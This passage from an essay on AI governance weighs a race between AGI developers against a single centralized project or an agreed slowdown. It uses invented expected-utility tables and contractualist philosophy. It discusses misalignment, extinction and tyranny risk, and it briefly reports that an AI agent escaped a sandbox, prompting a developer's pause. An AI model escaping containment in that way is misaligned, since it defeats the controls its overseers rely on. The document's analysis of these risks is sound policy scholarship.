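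Rawls's veil of ignorance requires people to disregard certain facts, so it applies even when those facts are known. A defender can still ask what Americans would accept if they disregarded their nationality. But asking them to disregard it is a moral request, and people who already expect to win may have no selfish reason to comply.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this comparison are invented to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates of the real risks. A good future has a utility of 100, lasting tyranny 20, and extinction 0, which means that life under tyranny is worth living but much worse than life in a good future.

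| Option | Extinction | Lasting tyranny | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Single project | 10% | 15% | 75% |

The project halves the risk of extinction but triples the risk of tyranny. The expected utilities are:

Race: (0.20 × 0) + (0.05 × 20) + (0.75 × 100) = 76

Project: (0.10 × 0) + (0.15 × 20) + (0.75 × 100) = 78

The project scores 2 points higher than the race. But tyranny might be worse than extinction, for example because the rulers could make people suffer indefinitely. If tyranny has a utility of −50, the project scores 67.5, which is 5 points lower than the race's 72.5.

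The general condition follows from subtracting one total from the other. Each percentage point of extinction risk that the project removes is worth the difference between a good future and extinction. Each point of tyranny risk that it adds costs the difference between a good future and tyranny. The project has the higher expected utility if

(fall in extinction risk) × (good − extinction) > (rise in tyranny risk) × (good − tyranny)

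With tyranny at 20, the left side is 0.10 × 100 = 10 and the right side is 0.10 × 80 = 8. With tyranny at −50, the right side rises to 0.10 × 150 = 15.

In this example the two risks change by the same amount, so the chance of a good future is 75% either way. The project exchanges a 10% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of tyranny, so it is the better choice whenever tyranny is better than extinction. If the changes were unequal, the exact utility of tyranny would matter more. Each percentage point of extinction risk removed would justify up to 1.25 points of added tyranny risk if tyranny had a utility of 20, but only two thirds of a point if it had a utility of −50.

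People disagree about whether life under a permanent tyranny would be worth living, and a party behind a thick veil does not know which view she holds. If she thinks the utility is either 20 or −50, she should favour the project only if she is more than about 71% confident that the utility is 20.

The next table adds the other two rules for choosing behind the veil. The risk-weighted figures use Buchak's formula and, as before, a cautious function that squares each probability.

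| Utility of tyranny | Rule | Race | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Expected utility | 76 | **78** |
| 20 | Risk-weighted expected utility | 57.8 | **61.2** |
| 20 | Maximin | 0 | 0 |
| −50 | Expected utility | **72.5** | 67.5 |
| −50 | Risk-weighted expected utility | **51.4** | 42.4 |
| −50 | Maximin | −50 | −50 |

If tyranny is valued at 20, the guaranteed minimum is 0. The race offers an 80% chance of at least 20 and a 75% chance of a further 80, so its risk-weighted score is (0.64 × 20) + (0.5625 × 80) = 57.8. The project scores higher, at 61.2, because its 90% chance of at least 20 raises the first term to 0.81 × 20. If tyranny is valued at −50, the guaranteed minimum is −50 and the race scores higher. The race has a 95% chance of avoiding tyranny and scores −50 + (0.9025 × 50) + (0.5625 × 100) = 51.4, while the project has an 85% chance and scores −50 + (0.7225 × 50) + (0.5625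 × 100) = 42.4.

In both cases, caution keeps the winner the same and widens the gap, from 2 to 3.4 when tyranny is better than extinction and from 5 to 9 when tyranny is worse. A cautious person gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome, so she favours the project if she thinks that outcome is extinction and the race if she thinks it is tyranny. A defender of centralization therefore cannot appeal to caution without first arguing that extinction is worse than tyranny.

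Maximin produces a tie between the single project and the race because it ignores probabilities. Both could end in extinction or in tyranny, so their worst outcomes are the same. Comparing the second-worst outcomes does not break the tie, since those are the same too. Maximin would favour the project only if the project eliminated the worst outcome. Rawls's own defence of maximin would not apply here anyway, because it requires an option with an acceptable minimum, and neither option has one.

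### Adding an agreed slowdown

Besides a race or a monopoly, the parties could choose to have several developers that agree to slow down. Suppose this reduces the risk of extinction to 5% and carries a 10% risk of tyranny, which is higher than in the race because somebody would need the power to enforce the agreement. That leaves an 85% chance of a good future, with a utility of 95 because its benefits arrive later. Bostrom and colleagues explain that delay could matter to people alive today because some of them might die before advanced AI produced treatments that would have saved them.

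With tyranny valued at 20, the slowdown has an expected utility of (0.05 × 0) + (0.10 × 20) + (0.85 × 95) = 82.75, which is higher than that of either the race or the project. With tyranny at −50, its expected utility falls to 75.75 but is still the highest. The slowdown also ranks first under risk-weighting, at 72.2 with tyranny at 20 and 59.1 with tyranny at −50.

Adding the slowdown changes what the parties would choose, even though it doesn't change how the race compares with the project. A defender who compares the project only with a race shows at most that the project is better than a race. If the slowdown is feasible, parties who know about it would reject the project even with tyranny at 20.

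These figures assume that the slowdown agreement holds. If it might collapse into an ordinary race, the agreement still has a higher expected utility than the project as long as the chance of collapse is below about 70%, with tyranny valued at 20. But a collapse could be worse than an ordinary race if one developer had cheated and secretly gained a lead. If a collapse had an expected utility of only 60, the agreement would have a higher expected utility than the project only if the chance of collapse was below about 21%.

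Whether an agreement would hold depends partly on what countries expect to gain by breaking it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3 units. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

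Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs. They argue that racing creates serious risks for the winner as well as the loser, and that the winner might not be able to dominate other countries. If racing alone were worth less than 3, each country would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to hold back too. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that cooperation and deterrence can influence an opponent's choice.

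People behind the veil would agree to restraint even if the supporters of racing are right about the payoffs, because a person with an equal chance of being in either country expects 3 units if both hold back and only 2 if one or both race. Real governments might still not keep such an agreement.

Some developers have begun to discuss a slowdown. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on capability would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what AI systems do. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a company did not comply. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has offered to collaborate on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he warns that a limit based on how well a model predicts text would have drawbacks. This measure covers only the first stage of training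 and leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination on the pace of development. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an independent monitoring group found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. So a slowdown is a serious proposal, but the companies have not yet shown they can agree on one.

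### Whether one project would make misalignment less likely

In the worked comparison, the project's only assumed advantage is that it halves the risk of extinction. The main argument for this assumption is that competition discourages caution. Bostrom and colleagues expect developers in a race to invest less in safety research, to resist delays for testing, and to avoid control methods that make their systems slower or more expensive to run.

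Fear of a catastrophe might not make competitors wait to deploy AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor, whoever caused it. Each competitor faces the same potential loss whether it or a rival deploys first, so even a very large catastrophe gives it no reason to wait. It would have a reason if waiting made everyone safer, for instance because its rivals had agreed to wait too.

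OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that a developer can pause despite competitive pressure. The disadvantage OpenAI describes supports the case for reducing competition, although the company had a reason to emphasize it because it was arguing for shared rules.

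The assumption could be wrong, because a single Western project might go faster rather than slower. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought argue that if politicians justify centralization as a way to beat China, they will find it harder to pause later, even with a comfortable lead. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country might start a preventive war if it believed a rival's AGI would let the rival dominate it. The worked comparison leaves out war, which the parties would need to include.

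MacAskill's proposed coalition would deliberately speed up development at first. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it could get far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner, but thinks the ability to stop and start is worth it. The benefit depends on the project actually stopping when it needs to.

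According to Hastings-Woodhouse, both technical staff and leaders in a centralized project would need a way to trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would need legal authority to refuse new training runs, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that without enough caution and security, such a project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

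People who agree that a project would halve the risk may still disagree about how much that matters, because their estimates of the risk differ. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. If it were 10% in a race and the project halved it, people who valued tyranny at 20 could accept at most 6.25 percentage points of added tyranny risk. Someone who thought that a race had a 50% chance of causing extinction could accept about 31 points. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that their conclusion against centralization could be wrong if misalignment is more dangerous than they believe.

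### Whether one project would make tyranny more likely

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that people cannot reliably use an AGI to seize power unless it does what they want. Solving alignment therefore reduces the risk that AI will take over but makes it easier for humans to do so. In the worked comparison, humanity survives 80% of races and falls under tyranny in 5%, so 6.25% of the races it survives end in tyranny. If the same rate applied to the single project, its tyranny risk would be about 5.6%, slightly higher than in the race because humanity would survive more often. The other 9.4 points of the project's 15% tyranny risk come from the assumption that a single project makes a seizure of power more likely.

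A monopoly would remove the competitors who might expose wrongdoing, and it would also control technology that could weaken older restraints on rulers. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance might let a government survive without the support of the public or of other powerful people. Past dictators have needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but machines could do much of the work those people did.

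The leaders of a single AGI project may not keep behaving well, even if they start with good intentions. People with roughly equal power depend on one another, which gives them reasons to behave well even when their motives are mixed. Leaders who no longer needed anyone's cooperation would lose those reasons, and the prospect of so much power would attract people who wanted it for themselves. Several competing projects would preserve some mutual dependence, though they might collude if there were very few of them.

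Even a project that governs well is open to objection. If its leaders could do whatever they liked, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, as a slave depends on a kind master's. This lowers the value of the good future, whatever the probability of tyranny. If a good future under the project has a utility of 95 because nobody could remove its leaders, and tyranny has a utility of 20, the project's expected utility falls from 78 to 74.25, below the race's 76. The project does worse than the race whenever the utility of its good future is below about 97.3. A person could therefore reject the project because she wants to be able to remove her rulers, even if she does not expect them to mistreat her.

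A coalition with real public support and oversight would answer part of this objection, but its organisers might have little time to win that support if AI progressed very quickly.

Defenders of centralization can reply that a race may also end with one winner. In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill argues that a private company would by default align its AGI either to its chief executive or to its corporate governance, and that aligning it to the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. If the race had the same 15% risk of tyranny as the project, its chance of a good future would fall to 65%, and its expected utility would fall to 68 if tyranny has a utility of 20. The project's expected utility would be 10 higher than the race's whatever the utility of tyranny, because the project would have a lower risk of extinction and the same risk of tyranny.

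MacAskill's coalition would try to keep its own risk of tyranny low by dividing encrypted copies of the model among its founding members and giving each member government a switch to shut down the data centres. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project, but they would protect less well if the member governments acted together against everyone else.

The concentrated power that makes tyranny possible might also reduce the risk of extinction. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that advanced AI will help people invent a cheap weapon capable of destroying humanity. Stopping everyone from building it could require a single authority or very intrusive surveillance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by contrast, says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", though OpenAI has a commercial interest in remaining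 independent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that reducing one risk always means accepting more of the other. They suggest that less racing, independent risk assessments and clearer liability for harm could reduce both. They also warn that putting powerful AI in a few hands increases the danger of misuse, so their argument supports regulation or an agreed slowdown more than a monopoly.

Hadshar and Davidson think that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by people close to the government, or an accountable body that shares its models with competing companies. The parties would want to judge these separately and might accept only the second.

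## The test of reasonable rejection

Someone behind the veil of ignorance can weigh one person's loss against other people's gains, because she might turn out to be any of them. Scanlon's contractualism restricts this kind of trade. Its test is whether the organisers of a project could justify it to each person separately, including the person who does worst under it. If they could, the defender would have a version of the first premise that does not depend on predicting what anyone would choose.

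### Scanlon's formula

Scanlon set out his test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it would be "disallowed by any set of principles for the general regulation of behaviour" which nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". "Informed" excludes agreement based on false beliefs, and "unforced" excludes agreement people give only because they are in a weak position to refuse.

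The formula applies directly to principles and only through them to acts. A principle states that certain facts give anyone a sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, explains why considering acts one at a time would be too narrow. A single act of pollution may shorten someone's life by less than a minute, but many such acts can do her serious harm. People also want assurance about what others will do, as when a householder wants to be able to count on strangers staying out of her home. A principle that allowed strangers in whenever it did some good would take away that security even if nobody ever came.

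To reject a principle, a person needs a complaint, which is a reason she has on her own behalf. She cannot complain for a group or cite the value of something impersonal, such as a rainforest. She also cannot object that the principle permits wrong acts, because the test is supposed to settle which acts are wrong. But her complaint need not be about her well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that allows only a privileged racial group to walk on the grass. Someone outside the group can object to how the rule treats her, even if she would rather nobody walked on the grass.

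Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism* that only "generic" reasons count in this test. These are reasons that anyone in a given position would have, whatever her particular aims, such as reasons to avoid bodily harm, to be able to rely on other people's assurances, and to control what happens to one's own body. To assess a rule about AGI, we would therefore ask what developers typically lose when a government stops their work, regardless of how much a particular founder minds.

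The last step is to compare individual complaints one against another. For each principle that people could adopt, we find the person with the strongest complaint against it. We then choose the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest. A person cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens her if every alternative would burden someone else more.

In Scanlon's best-known example, a piece of equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. We can help him only by interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final for 15 minutes, while millions of people are watching. If we added up the viewers' enjoyment, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon instead compares Jones with each viewer in turn. Each viewer would lose at most 15 minutes of football, so none of them can reasonably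 reject a principle that requires us to rescue Jones, while Jones can reasonably reject one that leaves him there.

For the same reason, a defender of centralization could not justify one person's subjection on the grounds that the project would make billions of consumers slightly richer. She would have to show that someone would otherwise bear a burden at least as heavy.

### Why the test is not about consent

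Unlike Rawls's parties, the people in Scanlon's test know who they are, and they take account of one another because they want principles they can justify to everyone else. This can change the outcome. Harsanyi's chooser might well let the match continue if she had a one-in-several-million chance of being Jones, whereas in Scanlon's test Jones's complaint is just as strong however many people are watching.

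The test also differs from asking people whether they agree. Suikkanen points out that some people care so little about their own interests that they accept bad treatment. If their acceptance were enough, it would be right to mistreat them. Other people refuse reasonable demands out of greed or stubbornness, and their refusal does not make the demands wrong. So neither a poll in favour of a single AGI project nor a laboratory's protest against it would show whether the project was justified.

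Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have for rejecting principles. On this view, a defender of centralization would not have to show that an imaginary agreement binds real people. If nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting the project, imposing the project would wrong nobody. Critics reply that the idea of agreement is then redundant.

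### A principle that would permit one project

To apply the test, the defender needs a principle. One candidate is this:

*If competition to build AGI would put everyone at grave risk of death, one project may take control of AGI development and stop its rivals, whether or not the people affected have agreed.*

The simplest alternative forbids anyone to impose a project and leaves developers free to race. The table sets out the main complaints.

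| Who complains | Complaint | Principle it counts against | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person whom a race would kill | She loses her life because nobody stopped the developers | The one that forbids a project | Effective limits on the race |
| A person under a power nobody can remove | She depends on her rulers' goodwill for the rest of her life, and may suffer badly if they are cruel | The one that permits a project | A fixed term and a way to remove the project's leaders |
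| A developer whom the project shuts out | He loses his work, his investment and his influence over the technology | The one that permits a project | Compensation, or a place in the project |
| A citizen with no voice | Other people decide her future without asking her | Both, since competing companies do not ask her either | A vote, or real representation |

Death in an AI race and subjection under a centralized project may never happen, and contractualists disagree about how much this uncertainty weakens a complaint. The easiest first step is to compare the complaints as though each harm would occur.

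The developer's loss is much smaller than the loss of a life, even if he would have been careful. His ownership of the company does not settle the matter, because the rules of property must also pass the test of reasonable rejection. But he can also object to the general effects of the principle, since nobody could safely build a business if governments could take over any business by alleging a danger.

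Scanlon discusses a similar problem about promises. A promise may be broken when keeping it would leave a third person in serious need, but not whenever breaking it would do slightly more good, since promises would then be worthless. Similarly, the candidate principle might survive the developer's objection if "grave risk" were a demanding condition and someone other than the organisers had to confirm that it was met.

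Another general effect is harder to deal with. A principle applies to everyone, so the Chinese government could invoke this one as readily as the American government could. If each thought it was entitled to stop the other, they might race to become the one permitted project. Scanlon finds a comparable flaw in a principle that would entitle people to someone else's organ whenever they would benefit from it more than that person would. A patient who received an organ could not rely on keeping it, because another patient might soon benefit from it more. A principle that permits "one project" gives little protection unless it also specifies which project.

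A citizen who has no say in how AI is developed has a weaker complaint than a person who dies because of a race to build it. If the only options were an unelected project and a fatal race, she could not reasonably reject the project. But the organisers could often give her some say without making the project much less safe. She can therefore reasonably reject a principle that lets them ignore her when they have time to consult her.

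The hardest comparison is between the person whom a race would kill and the person who would live under a power nobody can remove. If the rulers are cruel, a lifetime of abuse may be as bad as death or worse. But if they are kind, their subject may have a long and comfortable life, and her complaint seems weaker than that of someone who dies.

Scanlon gives a reason to doubt that each of us could settle this by asking which fate we would choose for ourselves. Sometimes a person has sufficient reason to choose either of two options. For example, she might have sufficient reason to give up secure possession of her own organs in return for a claim on other people's, and also sufficient reason to refuse. Even if she has sufficient reason to accept the exchange for herself, she may not have sufficient reason to impose it on someone who could reasonably refuse. Similarly, a person who would rather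 live under the project than face a race may not have sufficient reason to impose the project on someone who could reasonably refuse it. However, the race also imposes its dangers on people who would rather have the project, and neither arrangement lets each person decide for herself.

### Whether good rulers leave anything to complain about

A person behind the veil could reject even a well-run project because nobody could remove its leaders. The philosopher Niko Kolodny's *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022) helps explain why this might count as a complaint. He argues that we cannot fully explain our political convictions by two familiar kinds of claim, the claim that others should improve our situation and the right not to have them invade our bodies or property. He attributes the "stubborn residue" to claims against being inferior to another individual in a social hierarchy.

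Kolodny's main example is the state. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, explains that both liberals and libertarians think even a just state that improves everyone's circumstances has to answer a complaint, which they usually trace to the state's use of force. Kolodny disagrees, because he thinks the same complaint would arise against a state that used no force. Its officials are only other people, yet they have vastly superior power that nobody can escape.

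If Kolodny is right, an AGI project could disarm its opponents without bloodshed, make everyone rich and still have to justify its power to its subjects. The project's leaders could not justify it by leaving every decision to the AGI if they determined the AGI's aims, because people would still be subordinate to the leaders.

Kolodny does not object to every inequality of power. Wilson's (2024) review of Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* describes several "tempering factors" that make an inequality less objectionable, such as being brief, easy to escape or limited to a few matters. A state's power is usually none of these, but its officials can have no more discretion than their jobs require, and everyone subject to them can have an equal opportunity to influence them. Citizens should also be able to choose their highest officials, overrule them and give them instructions that they follow. The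 de facto world government that MacAskill describes could lack all of these safeguards. Adding an election might not be enough. Sharp observes that a million bondsmen who elect their next master are still in bondage. On Sharp's reading, Kolodny would agree that equal influence has to come with other limits on power.

Sharp also doubts that Kolodny has explained why inferiority is bad in itself. Claims to improvement rest on a familiar interest in flourishing, but Kolodny names no similar interest behind claims against inferiority. Someone who thinks hierarchy is bad only because it leads to oppression will say that the subjects of a truly benevolent project have lost nothing.

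Subordination can still count as a complaint under Scanlon's test, because people can object to how a principle treats them as well as to how it affects their welfare. It is harder to say how strong the complaint is. It seems strong enough to justify rejecting a project whose only advantage is prosperity, or an irremovable project when a removable one would protect people almost as well. But if the only alternative were everyone's death, few people could reasonably reject the project on this ground.

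### Less burdensome alternatives

As with the veil of ignorance, the project must be compared with other alternatives as well as with a race, because a complaint against the project may fail when it is compared with one alternative but succeed when it is compared with another.

Scanlon makes this point with Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can easily save a child from drowning in a pond. If she often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised, the duty to rescue them may become a heavy burden. She may still have to save each child, but she can object to a principle that permits everyone else to do nothing about the danger when they could put up a fence or hire a lifeguard. Scanlon also holds that people must comply with an established practice only if it is not "unnecessarily burdensome or unfair".

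One alternative to a single project is a treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states postpone it until they can make it safe, which could take decades. The paper reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argues that even this figure raises the question of how governments should respond. It accepts that a halt would give up some of AI's benefits and create some routes to authoritarian rule, but considers the danger of authoritarian rule greater on the present course.

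If a halt succeeded, nobody would have a superintelligence to dominate everyone else with. A person who would have lived under the project can therefore reject the candidate principle if the halt would prevent a catastrophe equally well and burden nobody more than the project would burden her. Developers would lose about as much under the halt as under the project.

The halt is an alternative only if the major powers would join it, since otherwise it protects nobody. But the organisers of a project could not cite the powers' refusal if they had never tried to negotiate. Scanlon argues that when people need a shared norm and none exists, each must make at least some effort to establish one. The candidate principle must therefore also require that the organisers first seriously tried to reach any less burdensome agreement that would reduce the danger as much. This condition makes the principle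 harder to reject, but it also means the principle permits fewer projects.

A halt also creates a complaint. Suppose that a safe, well-governed project would have discovered a cure for a woman's disease, and that under the halt she dies before anyone discovers it. She loses her life, while a person living under the project would lose only the power to remove their rulers. If we compare complaints one against one, the patient's is stronger, even if she is the only patient and eight billion people would otherwise live under the project. Many people will think a test with this result is flawed.

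### Whether the numbers count

Critics of contractualism first raised the problem with simpler cases. Suppose a rising tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each swimmer has an equally strong complaint against being left to die. If complaints can't be added together, the lifeguard has no reason to save the five rather than the one. Perhaps she should toss a coin, which would give everyone a 50% chance. Some contractualists accept this answer, but most people think she should save the five.

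Scanlon originally replied that numbers can break ties. If each rock held one swimmer, their claims would balance. When one rock holds more people, a rescuer who still tosses a coin acts as though the additional swimmers were not there, and any of them can object that her presence has made no difference.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka replied that this is not a further personal reason to reject the principle. Scanlon now agrees, and thinks he was wrong to compare each complaint with only the strongest complaint on the other side. If principles must take everyone's reasons into account, a person who wants to reject a principle has to consider everyone who would suffer if she succeeded.

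He proposes that equal complaints "counterbalance" each other. Suppose Ann is alone on one rock, and Ben and Carl are on the other. Ann wants to reject a principle that permits the lifeguard to save the two men. Her reason to live counterbalances Ben's, but Carl's remains, so her rejection is unreasonable. Ben, however, can reasonably reject a principle that permits the lifeguard to save only Ann. Her reason to live counts against his rejection, but Carl's counterbalances it, so Ben's own reason is sufficient. The lifeguard must therefore save both men, although nobody has combined their complaints into a larger one.

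This method works when everyone stands to lose the same thing. When the harms differ, as when a lifeguard could save either one person from death or many people from paralysis, somebody has to decide how many cases of paralysis can counterbalance a death. Scanlon does not know of a satisfactory general answer. He allows that enough lesser complaints could make it unreasonable for the person facing death to reject a principle. The patient in the example would then have to consider everyone who would live under the project, and their complaints together might counterbalance hers.

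Counting numbers in this way is compatible with rescuing Jones from the transmitter room. Complaints add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and Scanlon doubts that a stranger's brief enjoyment is relevant when someone else is in great pain. The number of viewers would matter if the station were deciding when to do routine maintenance. Scanlon admits that relevance is broadly a moral question and he has no general account of it. Permanent subordination is a much more serious burden than missing part of a football match, so it is likely to be relevant even when lives are at stake.

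Derek Parfit recommended more drastic changes in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. He imagines that Jack and a million other people are 25 and will all die at 30. Doctors can enable either Jack alone to live to 70 or everyone, including Jack, to live to 35. Under the one-against-one comparison, Jack's claim to 40 more years outweighs anyone else's claim to five, so the doctors must treat only him. Parfit calls this clearly false. He thinks it would be better to give everyone five more years even if there were only six or seven other patients.

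He concludes that people should be able to object on behalf of a group. He thinks utilitarians are right to count numbers but wrong to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed, and he would correct this by giving stronger claims to people who are worse off. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, suggests the less drastic remedy of denying that people can always complain about a benefit they do not receive. If a public health service with a duty to everyone gave many patients a small benefit, Jack might have no decisive complaint about the larger benefit he missed.

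Parfit also wanted to allow impersonal reasons, so that people could reject a principle because it would make the world worse, even if it was worse for nobody. His main example concerns people not yet born. Scanlon accepts that such reasons exist but excludes them because they do not concern what we owe to other individuals.

Admitting impersonal reasons would give both sides of the argument about a single project something to add. Its defenders could say that extinction would end human civilization as well as killing everyone alive. Its opponents could say that a permanent tyranny would ruin humanity's future. They would then have to argue about which outcome is worse, as they did behind the veil. The person living under the project would also lose some of the protection Scanlon's test gives her, because the organisers could answer her complaint by saying that the world as a whole goes better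 with her under their rule.

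## Risk in the contractualist test: complaints before and after the outcome is known

So far the comparison of complaints has treated death and subjection as certain, although each person faces only a chance of them. Contractualists allow for this in two ways. A person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome on the ex ante view, and on what actually happens to them on the ex post view.

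### Frick's vaccination cases

The standard examples come from the philosopher Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we must choose one vaccine for all of them:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
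- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already identify by their genes.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains how the two views differ. On the ex post view we must choose vaccine 1, because about 1,000 children will die if we choose vaccine 2, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg. On the ex ante view, each child's complaint against vaccine 2 is only 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death, so we should choose vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 is still worse than vaccine 1 on the ex ante view, because 1,000 particular children would have no chance of survival.

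Frick defends the ex ante view by considering one child at a time. Suppose that for Ann, full health has a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Her expected value is 8 with vaccine 1 and 9.99 with vaccine 2, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to every other child. However things turn out, we can tell each child that we did what was best for them, given what we knew. Scanlon originally held the ex post view, but he changed his mind and credited an early version of Frick's article.

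James reaches the same conclusion from a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. If people can complain about any harm they end up suffering, most public policy is hard to justify, since almost any large programme eventually kills somebody. But if only expected outcomes matter, contractualism may turn into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James accepts the ex ante view and argues it need not lead to this result, because people can have reasonable complaints about a risk even when it improves their overall prospects.

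Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a rule that would select a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Everyone might expect to gain from the research, since each person would have little chance of being selected. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to permit such rules. James replies that the low probability of selection does not settle the matter, because we also have to weigh a person's interest in controlling her own body against the lives the experiments could save. The complaint against leaders nobody can remove could likewise survive even if a centralized project improved everyone's prospects.

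### Victims nobody can name

Critics of the ex ante view think it lets us ignore people merely because we do not know who they are. Suikkanen discusses an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, in which 100 labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove the mine, but you will catch pneumonia if you do. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as your illness. Each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury, so on the ex ante view each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. The view therefore permits you to leave the mine in place, although you know that somebody will be badly hurt.

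Rüger makes a similar objection with a story about a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will kill everyone unless you choose whether he fires at Zeta, whose box is made of ordinary glass, or at the other 25 hostages. Their thicker glass would stop the bullets, but it would crack and disfigure them, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists agree that you should save Zeta. In a second version, the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the ordinary one. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain fires at that box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, you should then let him kill the person in the ordinary box.

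Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make this difference, and concludes that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post view. He also gives a medical version, in which we have tested the million children and know that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has erased their names. The ex ante view permits the vaccine while the names are missing and forbids it once somebody recovers the file.

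Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to answer this objection without giving up the ex ante view. He uses three cases by Michael Otsuka, in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen in one of two ways. One would cost a Florida man called Bob Johnson his leg. The other would endanger 40 million Californians, and the cases differ in how:

- In *Dust*, a cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition.
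- In *Wheel*, a truly random roulette wheel in the sky will select one Californian to die.
- In *Guns*, a separate gun points at each Californian and has a one in 40 million chance of firing.

On the available evidence, each Californian faces the same tiny risk in all three cases. But in Dust one particular person is already certain to die, even though nobody knows who. Steuwer holds that this person's complaint counts in full and outweighs Bob's. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel spins, so each Californian has only a tiny complaint and the government may save Bob's leg. On this "objective ex ante" view, a complaint's strength depends on whether the person's fate is already settled, not on whether we know who she is. The view would protect the hostage in the opaque box, because somebody is already standing behind the ordinary glass.

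The Guns case is difficult for the ex post view because there is a 37% chance that nobody will die. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should consider the complaint of the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, and discount it for the chance that no gun fires, but not for the chance that the victim could have been someone else.

Suikkanen combines the two views. He agrees with ex post contractualists that people should judge a principle by how it has affected them, but he thinks its effects include the risks they had to live with as well as the harms they suffered. He argues that this "risk-acknowledging" view avoids the main objections to both. To apply it, we need to compare harms that happened with risks that never led to harm, which is difficult when the harm is death or permanent subjection.

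### How this can reverse the verdict on a single project

Extinction and tyranny spread their harms differently. If AI causes extinction, everyone dies, so each person's chance of dying this way is the same as the chance of extinction. A tyranny would probably treat some people much worse than others, and people may not know beforehand who the victims will be. Each person's chance of becoming a victim is then lower than the chance that there will be victims.

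The invented figures used earlier for people behind the veil illustrate the effect. A race has a 20% risk of extinction and a 5% risk of tyranny, while a single project has a 10% risk of extinction and a 15% risk of tyranny. A good future has a utility of 100 and extinction has a utility of 0. Suppose now that a tyranny would persecute 5% of the population, whose lives would have a utility of −50, and that everyone else's life under the tyranny would have a utility of 20.

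| Person | Expected utility under a race | Expected utility under a single project |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who does not know how a tyranny would treat her | 75.8 | **77.5** |
| Someone a tyranny would leave alone | 76 | **78** |
| Someone a tyranny would persecute | **72.5** | 67.5 |

On the ex ante view, the first row describes everyone's position. The project improves each person's prospects by about 1.7, so on these figures nobody has a complaint against the candidate principle, which would let one project stop its rivals when a race puts everyone at grave risk.

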